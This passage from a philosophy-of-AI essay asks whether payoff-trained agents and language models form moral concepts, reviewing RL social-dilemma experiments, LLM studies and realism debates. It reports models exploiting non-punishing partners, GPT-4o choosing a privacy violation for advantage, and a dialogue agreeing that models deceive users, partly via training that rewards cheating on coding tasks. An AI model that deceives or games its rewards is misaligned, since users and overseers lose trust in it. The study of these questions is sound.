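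The learner's ratings of others varied in the same way. In the society that rated donors by their gifts, improving everyone's reputation benefited the learner, because partners with better reputations gave it more. It learned to rate every donor highly, including those who had given nothing. In another society, one partner was generous only while its reputation was high and another never gave. There the learner's ratings depended on how much the donor had given. An outsider could take these ratings for praise and blame, but they reflected what a donor had done only when accurate ratings benefited the learner.

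Lin and colleagues also removed one incentive by letting each donor meet each recipient only once, so the two couldn't build up a history of returning favours. Reputation could still bring rewards from others. The learner continued to give selectively, but it now rated everyone the same, and its payoff fell from 99 to 79 per cent of the benchmark for full cooperation. It may have failed to learn a better rule because the training signal for its ratings had shrunk to about a fifth of its former size, so the result doesn't show that it had lost all reason to rate others accurately.

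When the researchers switched to the Prisoner's Dilemma with two Stern Judging partners, the learner found another way to raise its payoff. It exploited partners in good standing, whom it was supposed to help under the norm, to get the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator.

The clearest evidence about partners who don't retaliate comes from Morri and colleagues. Their experiments used an agent that learns only from its own reward. When it compares moves, though, it adds an estimate of how well it would do in its partner's place to its own expected reward. One version always follows this combined score. Another keeps a running total of how far its partner's moves fall short of what a cooperative partner would do. When the total passes a threshold, this version defects for a set number of rounds, choosing moves that are bad for its partner, and then returns to cooperating.

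PPO, the selfish algorithm described earlier, cooperated with the version that punishes but learned to exploit the version that never does. It eventually earned 3.7 against the version that never punishes, which got 0.7, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The algorithm and its reward were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that training on payoff teaches an agent to treat a partner well only if mistreating that partner would lower the agent's own payoff.

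The result was different where cooperation paid without any threat. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt together, while one who leaves to forage gets 3 and the abandoned hunter loses 1. PPO earned 3.8 with the partner that never punishes, close to what it would get by always hunting together. The partner averaged 2.9, though its results varied widely between runs. In a third game, two agents could pick apples or do the unrewarded work of cleaning a river so that more apples grew. The pair's total reward was 18 with the partner that never punished and 16 with the one that did, but the uncertainty is large enough that either could be better. The selfish learner cleaned roughly as much beside the partner that never punished as beside a copy of itself, so a lack of punishment doesn't always lead to worse behaviour.

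A sceptic could object that these experiments show what an agent learns when cooperation doesn't pay, not what a cooperative agent does when cooperation stops paying. Morri and colleagues trained PPO separately against each kind of partner, so they didn't test whether a learner that had come to cooperate would stop when paired with a partner that couldn't punish it. A woman who grew up among people who never objected to being cheated might become a cheat, but an honest woman who moved to their town wouldn't necessarily start cheating.

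### Learners with a moral reward

Researchers can also build concern for others into the reward. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compared learners that received only their game payoff with learners whose rewards represented moral theories. One of the moral learners lost reward whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.

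Suppose the penalty is 4 and the other payoffs are the ones used earlier. In the last round with a partner who has been cooperating, such an agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4 = 1 for defecting, so it will cooperate, and more training will strengthen the habit. Hiding the choice from the partner makes no difference, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the partner finds out. But a powerless partner has no moves to make and can't cooperate, so a rule against betraying cooperators doesn't protect that partner.

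This agent would behave much better than most selfish learners, but its success would give no evidence about whether self-interest can teach morality, because its designers built in the rule. MacIntosh would add that it isn't constrained at all, since cooperating earns it the most reward.

The agents in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) can see what happens to other agents but not how rewarding it is for them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses what it has learned to estimate what it would have earned in another agent's position. The designers supply a rule for using that estimate, such as valuing the others' success or disliking inequality.

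In one game, agents must clean a river without reward so that apples keep growing for everyone. Agents that follow only their own reward fail to cooperate, but agents with the added rule succeed. The worst-off agent got more than twice as much when agents disliked inequality as when they could see one another's true rewards.

The agents of Mohamed and colleagues have something like Binmore's empathetic preferences, but they judge everyone's situation by their own tastes, whereas Binmore's observer judges Eve's situation by Eve's. If one agent gets a large reward from apples and another gets none, the first will estimate that it helps the second by leaving it the best apple tree. The agents learn to estimate another's position from their own rewards, but their designers gave them the reason to care about the result.

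### Language models in moral dilemmas

Language models can read a description of a dilemma, so researchers can test whether they respond to its moral side as well as its payoffs. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common fund. Each game came with a neutral description or one of three moral ones. In the moral versions, the model played a business partner who had signed a contract to report earnings truthfully, a manufacturer who could secretly use a harmful ingredient, or a technology company that could violate its users' privacy.

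After every round, each side learned what the other had done. The instructions also said that the process would repeat every month, so there was no known last round. But the main experiments still removed the incentive to cooperate, because the partner was a fixed program that either always cooperated or always defected. Nothing the model did could earn it better treatment or provoke retaliation.

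Suppose 88 customers want a household cleaner. If the rival uses the safe ingredient, the model's company gets 44 customers by doing the same and 66 by using the harmful one. If the rival uses the harmful ingredient, the company gets 22 by staying safe and 30 by using the harmful one too. The harmful choice therefore brought in more customers every month, whichever ingredient the rival used. But nobody told the models that their rivals would never respond to their choices, so a model might have cooperated early on in case the rival would reciprocate.

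The researchers measured how often each model cooperated or, in the common-fund game, what share it contributed. With neutral descriptions, the averages ranged from 0 to 34 per cent. With moral descriptions, they ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and every model cooperated more than with neutral ones. GPT-4o rose from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent. These averages cover five runs of each set-up. Rewording the instructions made little difference to the two models the researchers checked, so the results probably don't depend on a few particular phrases.

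Moral language clearly influenced the models, but other considerations often outweighed it. All nine cooperated less when a bad month could put them out of business. For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract case, where cheating hurt a partner, and lowest in the privacy case, where it hurt users who took no part in the game. This looks like the neglect of powerless people that critics of Gauthier worry about, but Backmann and colleagues suggest a simpler possible explanation. The two sides were partners in the contract case and competitors in the other two, and people also expect competitors to be less considerate. To separate these explanations, one would have to keep the relationship the same and change only who gets hurt.

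In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used language models to simulate a band of hunter-gatherers who could hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. The selfish type cared only about itself, the kin type about its family, the reciprocal type about those who cared in return, and the universal type about everyone. The researchers assigned the types through written instructions, and children inherited their parents' type.

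The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs, which fits Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that cooperation helps a type survive. The evidence for their finer comparisons is much weaker. They argue that universal helpers do best when it is hard to judge others' characters, and universal helpers did survive in all four runs with hidden types. But they also survived in four of the eight baseline runs. Even if hiding the types had no effect, their eight survivals across these twelve runs would include all four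 hidden-type runs about 14 per cent of the time. The researchers also say that universal helpers lead when agents have less time to talk, but reciprocal agents survived in more of those runs.

The runs with hidden types are a weak test of Gauthier's claim that conditional cooperation depends on people being able to read one another. Reciprocal agents, the closest to his constrained maximizers, survived in two of the four runs with hidden types and two of the eight baseline runs, where all agents could see each other's types. I see no sign that concealment harmed them, but so few runs might not reveal any harm even if Gauthier were right.

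Before the simulation began, these language models had learned from human text, including many stories about broken promises and ungrateful friends, so they can't show what an agent would learn from self-interest alone. A model told to be selfish is acting out a character that human writers have often described. In the simulation, selfish agents sometimes killed one another because they saw each other as dangerous rivals. Purely self-interested creatures might reason this way, or the agents might be reproducing how people imagine such creatures would reason.

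Language models are more useful for asking whether an agent can have a moral concept without acting on it. In one of the privacy cases, GPT-4o chose the data that its instructions had described as violating users' privacy, and gave the competitive advantage as its reason. It had learned the relevant words from people who cared about privacy, but like Hume's knave, it still chose the advantage.

### The missing test

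None of these experiments takes an agent that learned to cooperate from its own payoff, without language, and then removes the incentive. A direct test would train such agents in many games of unpredictable length, with partners who retaliate. The agents would also train on solitary tasks in which a marker signals the last round, after which any unspent resources disappear, so that researchers could check that they understand the marker. Other tasks would teach them to recognise when a partner can't see their move and when a partner can't respond. The researchers would then stop the training, introduce these signals into the cooperative games for the first time, and record what the agents do. They could later resume the training and measure how long any remaining cooperation lasts. For comparison, they would need one agent with a built-in penalty for betrayal and another that had been rewarded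 for making the cooperative move whatever its partner did, since the second would have only a habit of cooperating.

### From behaviour to motive

Defection would be the easier result to interpret. If an agent uses the marker correctly in its solitary tasks but defects the first time the marker appears in a game with a partner, then any concern it had for fairness was too weak to make it give up 2 units of reward. It might still cooperate if defecting gained it less, so varying the gain would show how much reward it will give up.

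An agent that kept cooperating would be harder to understand. If it cooperated when defecting would gain it 2 but not when it would gain 20, it would seem to be weighing its partner's interests or a norm against its own reward. If it cooperated however large the gain, it might be following an absolute principle or a reflex that ignores the gain, since both could produce the same behavior.

Changing the rules could help to distinguish an agent with a mere habit of cooperating from one that cares what happens to its partner. Suppose pressing the left button has always been the cooperative move, and the researchers swap the buttons so that pressing left now harms the partner. They show the agent the new effects before it plays, and they reward pressing left more than pressing right. The habitual agent will keep pressing left, while the one that cares about its partner will press right, even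 though it gets less reward and has never earned anything by cooperating that way.

Even this wouldn't completely rule out self-interest, because the agent might press right expecting the partner to repay it somehow, as partners usually did in training. Researchers can only ask people about such expectations and decide whether to believe the answer, but they can sometimes change an artificial agent's expectations directly. For example, they could alter the return that the forecasting agents of Weis and colleagues predict and see whether the agents' choices change. This would be harder in a network that makes no explicit forecast.

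Suppose researchers did all this and found an agent that gives up reward for its partner's sake and expects nothing in return. They would have ruled out strategy as its motive but still wouldn't know whether the motive was moral. A father who gets up at night to feed his baby usually does it out of love, without thinking of duty. Hume would count his affection as a virtue, while Kant would say an act done only from affection has no moral worth, even if the two agreed about everything the father did and felt.

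## What convergence among artificial agents would show, and what negative results would show

Studying one agent closely may reveal its motives, but it can't show whether other agents would have formed the same concepts. Suppose several research teams train very different agents, one to trade, another to forage and a third to share out radio channels. The teams work separately, reward each agent only for its own payoff and use no human text or examples, but all the agents still form similar concepts of a cheat and a fair share. Many people would feel that the agents had discovered something, and some would say it was morality.

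### Three explanations for one result

Naturalists like Sterelny and Fraser could say that the agents' concepts track moral facts, which are facts about what makes cooperation work. The concepts may instead be instrumental regularities, which recur because they serve almost any goal in a given kind of environment. An agent that collects apples and one that collects scrap metal both do better if they can spot a cheat. They also do better if they can tell when they are low on fuel, but nobody thinks the concept of being low on fuel tracks a moral fact. Or the similarity may depend on the agents' architecture and history. The teams may have used the same sort of neural network, or taken their games from the same textbook, and other agents would have formed other concepts.

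To illustrate with invented numbers how far convergence would favour each explanation, suppose all three start out equally likely. If the naturalist or instrumental explanation is true, dissimilar agents have a 0.8 chance of forming similar concepts, because both explanations imply that the environment favours those concepts. If the historical explanation is true, the chance is 0.2.

| Explanation | Chance of similar concepts if it is right | Its probability if the concepts are similar | Its probability if they are not |
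|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalist | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Instrumental | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Historical | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Each figure in the third column is the chance in the second column divided by that column's total, 1.8. The figures in the last column come from the same calculation, using the chances of finding no similarity, which are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.

Similar concepts among the agents would be good evidence against the historical explanation. But no finding would favor either the naturalist or the instrumental explanation over the other, because they predict the same observations and disagree about what the regularity is. Similarly, two astronomers can agree about Pluto's size and orbit but disagree about whether it is a planet, and more observations wouldn't settle their disagreement.

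Even the evidence against the historical explanation is weaker if the agents are alike. If they share a learning rule and a set of games, they might still have a 0.7 chance of developing similar concepts if that explanation is true. Finding similar concepts would then lower the explanation's probability only from a third to 0.30. Researchers can also create a similarity without noticing. If every team discards the runs in which its agents never cooperated, the teams will examine only agents that had some use for a concept like "partner who cheated".

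Convergence among ethical theories raises a related puzzle. Consequentialism, Kantianism and several of their rivals often recommend the same act, which seems to make the recommendation more trustworthy. Kappel, Andersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory* that explaining why is harder than most people would expect. Agreement among ten thermometers is reassuring only if each responds to temperature and they don't all have the same fault. Payoff-trained agents respond to reward, and naturalists and debunkers disagree about whether anything that affects reward is a moral fact.

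Non-naturalist realism isn't in the table. If moral facts have no effect on the physical world, as non-naturalists usually think, they can't have influenced what the agents learned, so neither result would be evidence for or against the existence of such facts.

### Whether a moral concept would reach further

Naturalists can object that the two explanations did equally well only because the example gave them the same number. If an agent's concept tracks facts about cooperation in general, the agent should apply it even where doing so brings no benefit. For example, it should classify a trader who cheats a stranger as a cheat, and an outcome that leaves a powerless partner with nothing as unfair. If the concept is merely useful, the agent should apply it only where doing so is useful.

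Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents with similar concepts have a 0.6 chance of applying them this widely if the naturalist explanation is true, and a 0.2 chance if any of the others is. If researchers found the wider reach, the probability of the naturalist explanation would rise from 0.44 to 0.71 and that of the instrumental one would fall to 0.24. If they looked and didn't find it, the probability of the naturalist explanation would fall to 0.29 and that of the instrumental one would rise to 0.57.

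To naturalists' credit, this prediction could fail, but their claim to the 0.6 is doubtful. A concept that perfectly tracked the norms Sterelny and Fraser have in mind might leave out powerless partners, who can't withdraw from cooperation. A naturalist who counts everyone affected has a better claim to the prediction, but she still has to explain why training on payoff would lead an agent to facts about all of them when its reward depends only on those who can affect it.

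The wider reach might also be useful to the agent. A trader who cheats strangers may cheat the agent next, so the agent has a selfish reason to notice. A general concept can also be simpler than one with exceptions. If an agent meets forty kinds of partner and only three can't retaliate, one idea of a fair share for all forty may be easier to learn, and the reward the agent misses by treating those three fairly may be too small to matter.

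The most informative cases are those where the agent can easily recognise powerless partners, has met many of them, and would earn more with a narrower concept of unfairness. If many kinds of agent still classed it as unfair to leave such a partner with nothing, that would be strong evidence against the instrumental explanation. An agent that recognised the unfairness and took everything anyway, like Hume's knave, would still confirm the naturalist's prediction, which is only about how agents classify the case.

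### Moral convergence in human history

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that human societies have been converging on liberal values, and that this is evidence for moral realism. He uses "liberal values" to mean treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. In the Middle Ages, people could face execution for gossip or stealing cabbages. Over the past two hundred years, a wave of abolitions has made slavery illegal in every country.

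Huemer thinks these changes came much too quickly for natural selection to explain, and that a purely cultural explanation would need large coincidences, because so many societies have moved in the same direction on so many issues, from torture to votes for women. He concludes that people have become more liberal because liberalism is true and they have gradually come to see this. He thinks people know some moral truths by intuition and careful reflection, much as they know mathematics, but he doesn't claim that this is easy or that most moral beliefs are knowledge.

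In *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, Cofnas (2019) rejects Huemer's assumption that moral views would drift apart if there were no moral facts to discover. Most people dislike being bullied, robbed or threatened with death, so majorities that gain power tend to make rules against such treatment. Nomadic foragers did this long ago, at least among men. Farming brought back rulers, who had armies, and resisting them took much longer. As societies become safer, their members also become more sensitive to violence and sympathise with more people, which makes them more liberal still. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor sympathy detects moral truth, since natural selection can explain why people have sympathy without assuming that moral truths exist.

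In his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), Cofnas describes how one group's success can inspire another. The American colonists fought for their own freedom but kept their slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman known as Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why, if the colonists had recognised a moral truth about equality, they didn't apply it to people like her. One answer is that people often recognise a truth but don't act on it when doing so would require a large sacrifice. Bett's case also lends some support to the naturalist's idea that a principle can apply more widely than the interests that produced it. Cofnas, however, suspects that she won because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement.

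Hopster (2019, *Explaining historical moral convergence*) also thinks the historical record fits antirealism better than Huemer's realism. Cofnas reports that Hopster puts more weight on what societies have shared, such as world wars, trade and a global culture that currently happens to be fairly liberal. Hopster's explanation is close to the historical explanation of convergence among agents, while Cofnas's appeal to self-interest is close to the instrumental one.

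Convergence among payoff-trained agents would support Cofnas against Huemer. The agents have no moral intuitions to reflect on, so their convergence would show that self-interest can lead separate learners to similar concepts without any moral insight. But it would support only part of Cofnas's explanation, which also relies on sympathy. He notes that people have become more concerned about animals, which can't protest on their own behalf. Agents that learned to punish cheats without having sympathy wouldn't help explain that change.

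Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, accepts most of Cofnas's historical account but draws a realist conclusion from it. Cofnas assumes that people who pursue their own interests aren't tracking moral truth. Arvan agrees that they aren't if moral truths are non-natural facts, but he defends the view that moral truths are about what best serves a person's ends, whatever those ends are. On this view, which he also attributes to Gauthier, people who became liberal because it served them were responding to moral truth.

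Arvan considers the objection that this reply assumes what it is supposed to prove. He answers that theories like his predict how convergence comes about, and that observers can test these predictions, as they test the law of gravitation. Gauthier expects people to accept fair terms because markets leave them with problems, such as pollution, that they can solve only by agreement. Arvan thinks it is imprudent for people to break norms against lying or theft because they don't know what their own futures will be like.

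Historians might well discover which mechanism is right. That would be evidence for Gauthier over Arvan, or the reverse, but not for either over Cofnas, who can accept whichever mechanism they find and still deny that there are moral facts. Arvan has an advantage over Huemer, whose moral facts have nothing left to explain once self-interest and sympathy have explained the trend. But Arvan needs a separate argument to answer Cofnas, one for identifying morality with enlightened self-interest, and he grants that philosophers still disagree about this.

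Arvan suspects that other naturalists will end up agreeing either with him or with Huemer. The philosopher Luco, for example, holds that moral thought evolved to promote well-being impartially. Arvan asks why anyone ought to do what moral thought evolved to do. He sees only two possible answers: it is a non-natural fact that they ought to, or doing so serves their own ends.

If Arvan is right, the naturalist and instrumental explanations are the same, so it isn't a problem that evidence can't separate them. An agent that learned a concept because it was useful would thereby have learned something about morality. But Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from oppression all their lives, which makes it unclear whether moral norms apply to them. For the same reason, it is unclear whether moral norms apply to an agent whose partner is powerless.

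### Natural and convergent abstractions

AI researchers have a related debate about why different learners arrive at the same concepts. A natural abstraction is a concept that many kinds of learner find because of how the world is structured. The usual example is temperature, a single number that sums up most of what matters, at a distance, about how the molecules in a gas move. A convergent abstraction is a concept that learners share because they faced similar pressures, and it may fail when those pressures change.

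*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains the second idea by comparison with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same seas without one, look very different. The post suggests that abstractions are often like this. All learners have limited memory and computing power, so they benefit from concepts that compress what they know. Describing an apple atom by atom would take something like 10²⁵ details, but for many purposes it is enough to treat it as one object with a position and a speed. Learners that live at our scale and do similar things should therefore share many of our concepts, though not all of them, and not under all conditions.

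Image-recognition programs show that agreement can be shallow. They label ordinary photographs much as people do, but a change that people barely notice can make a program label an apple as a toaster. The post describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained programs to give the same answer at several levels of sharpness. It was much harder to make these programs mislabel a picture, and the changes that succeeded made sense to people. For instance, a picture of an elephant altered to be labeled a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. The programs' concepts became more like ours only after the researchers changed how the programs processed images.

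Researchers could stress-test cooperation concepts in the same way. Suppose two agents agree about what is fair in a thousand ordinary games. The researchers then search for the division that the first agent rates fairest and show it to the second. If the second agent also rates it highly, the two concepts agree well beyond the cases the agents learned from. The agreement was shallow if the search instead turns up a 9/1 split that the first agent rates highly only because the offers arrived in an odd order.

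One commenter on the post found the distinction unclear. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, so a concept that needs further shared pressures isn't natural in the sense that interests researchers. The same commenter guessed that the human concept of good isn't a natural abstraction. Another suggested that intelligent social primates converge on this concept, but that intelligent creatures that lived like ants might lack it. A third replied that instincts differ from concepts, since people are neither complete egoists nor complete altruists yet have a concept of each. This point also applies to artificial agents, which wouldn't need a generous motive to have a concept of generosity.

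Showing that a cooperation concept is a natural abstraction would not show that it is a moral concept. The concept "partner who can hurt me" may be just as natural as "partner I have wronged". A concept that agents converge on could still track moral facts if the best norms depend on how a group lives, as Sterelny and Fraser believe. Evidence of convergence would count against the historical explanation, but not for or against the other two.

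The post's author is more interested in what follows for AI safety. Some people think training has given certain language models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If so, relying on such models would be safer than many people fear. If the concept is only convergent, it could match ours in most cases but diverge once people rely on it heavily or train a system hard to satisfy it. The author doesn't claim to know which is true and promises a later post on moral abstractions.

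### Whether language models have found the good

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a conversation with a sceptic named Gabriel, the AI safety researcher known as davidad argues that language models have already found a natural abstraction of good. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the most advanced models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but can still make a mistake in an exam. In his view, the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn almost all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent versions.

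Gabriel replies that neither people nor models have discovered any such abstraction. He argues that if morality were like calculating integrals, we would have an agreed definition and standard methods for solving whole classes of moral problems. davidad points out that mathematicians could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. This is a fair answer, since people can share a concept long before they can define it. But Gabriel also thinks that what people know about being good is scattered through the institutions they have built, and that a model that can play the part of a decent person has therefore captured little of it.

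Gabriel and davidad agree that models still deceive their users. davidad blames hostile instructions and training that rewards cheating on coding tasks, and thinks the models know better than they act. Gabriel sees the deception as evidence against the whole idea. davidad can defend his view because someone can have a moral concept and ignore it. But this defence makes his claim hard to test, since he can blame any bad behaviour on something that interfered with the concept.

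His positive evidence is weaker. He says that existing benchmarks capture the abstraction poorly and that he regained his belief in it by talking to language models. Gabriel objects that a person who spends hundreds of hours with a model comes to think in its terms, while the model adapts its answers to the person. Gabriel would give more weight to the impressions of someone who had tested many models in realistic moral situations and recorded whether they acted well.

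Another problem with treating the models' agreement as evidence that the good is a natural abstraction is that the models were trained on many of the same human books. If models from three companies all condemn lying, we would expect that whichever of the three explanations is right. davidad's idea that models correct human concepts suggests a better test. Researchers could train several models on different collections of writing from a period when most authors accepted slavery. If all the models condemned slavery, that would be stronger evidence than agreement about lying, although some authors in the collections might have condemned it too.

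davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Gabriel would count it as progress if people settled some long-standing disputes, such as those over abortion and prisons, and the solutions became common knowledge. He adds that this mustn't happen through a mass delusion brought on by language models. The condition is sensible. If millions of people consult the same few models, their agreement could simply reflect what the models told them.

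### Agents that don't cooperate

An experiment could also fail to find similar concepts, and what this shows depends on how it fails. In the simplest case, the agents never cooperate, often only because of how they were trained. For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 gives future rewards too little weight to benefit from cooperating under the payoffs used earlier, so if it defects, it has learned correctly. Learning at the same pace was also enough to make Wolfe and Plotkin's learners defect.

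If agents trained with many learning rules and many kinds of partner still didn't cooperate when cooperation would have benefited them, this would count against the claim that self-interest readily leads learners to cooperate. Naturalists and defenders of the instrumental explanation would have less reason to expect shared concepts. Gauthier's argument would lose little, because it is about what a rational agent would choose, and these learners may be bad at finding what is best for them. Binmore's account relies on a long history of biological and cultural evolution that a training run may not reproduce. The result wouldn't affect the views of Kant and Prichard, who never based morality on advantage, or non-naturalist realism, which makes no prediction about what payoff training produces.

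### Agents that cooperate without shared concepts

Three agents might cooperate equally well in different ways. One remembers who has cheated it, another uses win-stay, lose-shift and remembers only the last round, and a third forecasts its returns from each possible move. If this pattern held across many games, it would support the historical explanation and count against the other two. It would be a particular problem for a naturalist who thinks agents cooperate successfully because they recognise which norms support cooperation, since some of these agents would succeed without recognising those norms. It wouldn't be a problem for Gauthier, who asks what an agent is disposed to do and doesn't say how it must represent its partners, or for Binmore, who attributes the shared human procedure for judging fairness to human biology. Non-naturalists would again have no reason to change their minds.

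A negative result may arise because the games are too easy. An agent with one partner and two possible moves can do well by copying its partner's last move, so it doesn't need a concept of a cheat. If the surplus is always 10, it doesn't need a general concept of a fair share either.

The measurement may also miss a similarity. One agent might mark partners that have cheated and another might mark partners it can trust, so their internal states would look like opposites although they carry the same information. A better method would check whether one agent's categories predict how the other sorts new cases. If the researchers' method missed half of all real similarities, then with the invented numbers used earlier, finding none would raise the probability of the historical explanation from 0.33 to only 0.43, compared with 0.67 for a perfect method.

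### Shared concepts unlike human ones

The agents might agree with one another but disagree with us. For example, they might all judge partners by how long they can hold out, and treat a share as fair if it is what the partner could have got by refusing anything less. This would count against the view that the demands of cooperation alone lead to something like human morality. It might support Binmore's view that human standards of fairness come to reflect power too.

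Street would gain some support for her premise that creatures with a different history would have different values, because the agents would be real learners whose concepts differ from ours as a result of different pressures. A non-naturalist realist can reply that the agents have missed the moral truth, so the result doesn't undermine the belief that there is one. But the realist would have a greater need to explain how people came to know that truth if learners with another history so uniformly missed it.

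Naturalists can say, as Collier and Stingl's view allows, that the agents' concepts track moral facts about the agents' own way of life. But if naturalists say this about every concept that a group of agents shares, no result could count against their view. They would do better to state in advance which shared concepts they would regard as mistakes.

Before drawing any of these conclusions, researchers should ask whether the agents' world was enough like ours. Agents that have no young to raise, can't be injured and never meet a stranger have little use for many of our concepts. Researchers may also exaggerate the difference between agents and humans if they compare the agents' behaviour with the principles people profess, because people who say that power has nothing to do with fairness may still let it influence what they accept as fair.

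### Concepts that lapse when incentives go

Agents might also form concepts much like ours and then appear to abandon them when cooperation no longer benefits them. An agent that stops cooperating but can still identify cheats has kept the concept and lost only the motive to act on it. This would count against the expectation that training on payoffs would produce constraint in Gauthier's sense or a ballistic commitment. It wouldn't count against Gauthier's standard for moral cooperation, because by that standard the agent was only ever prudent. Binmore expects habits of fairness to fade when they stop being beneficial, and Kant would say that the agent never had a moral motive. Internalists will doubt that it ever had a moral concept, but externalists needn't.

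If more training leaves the agent unable to tell cheats from honest partners, it has lost the concept. This would be a problem for anyone who thinks the concept is a natural abstraction. Even an agent that exploits others wherever it can should find it useful to know who is honest, because honest partners are easier to exploit. But losing the concept wouldn't show that there was no moral fact for it to track. The facts about which norms sustain cooperation would not change, and non-naturalist realists can say the same about the moral facts they believe in.

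Such a lapse may also be an effect of the training method, since further training can erase any category that no longer affects an agent's reward. Researchers could check this by teaching the agent another category that is about equally hard to learn, such as which trees bear fruit in spring, and then making that category irrelevant to reward too. If the agent loses both at the same rate, the lapse is due to how the learning rule affects unused knowledge, not to anything special about concepts of cooperation.
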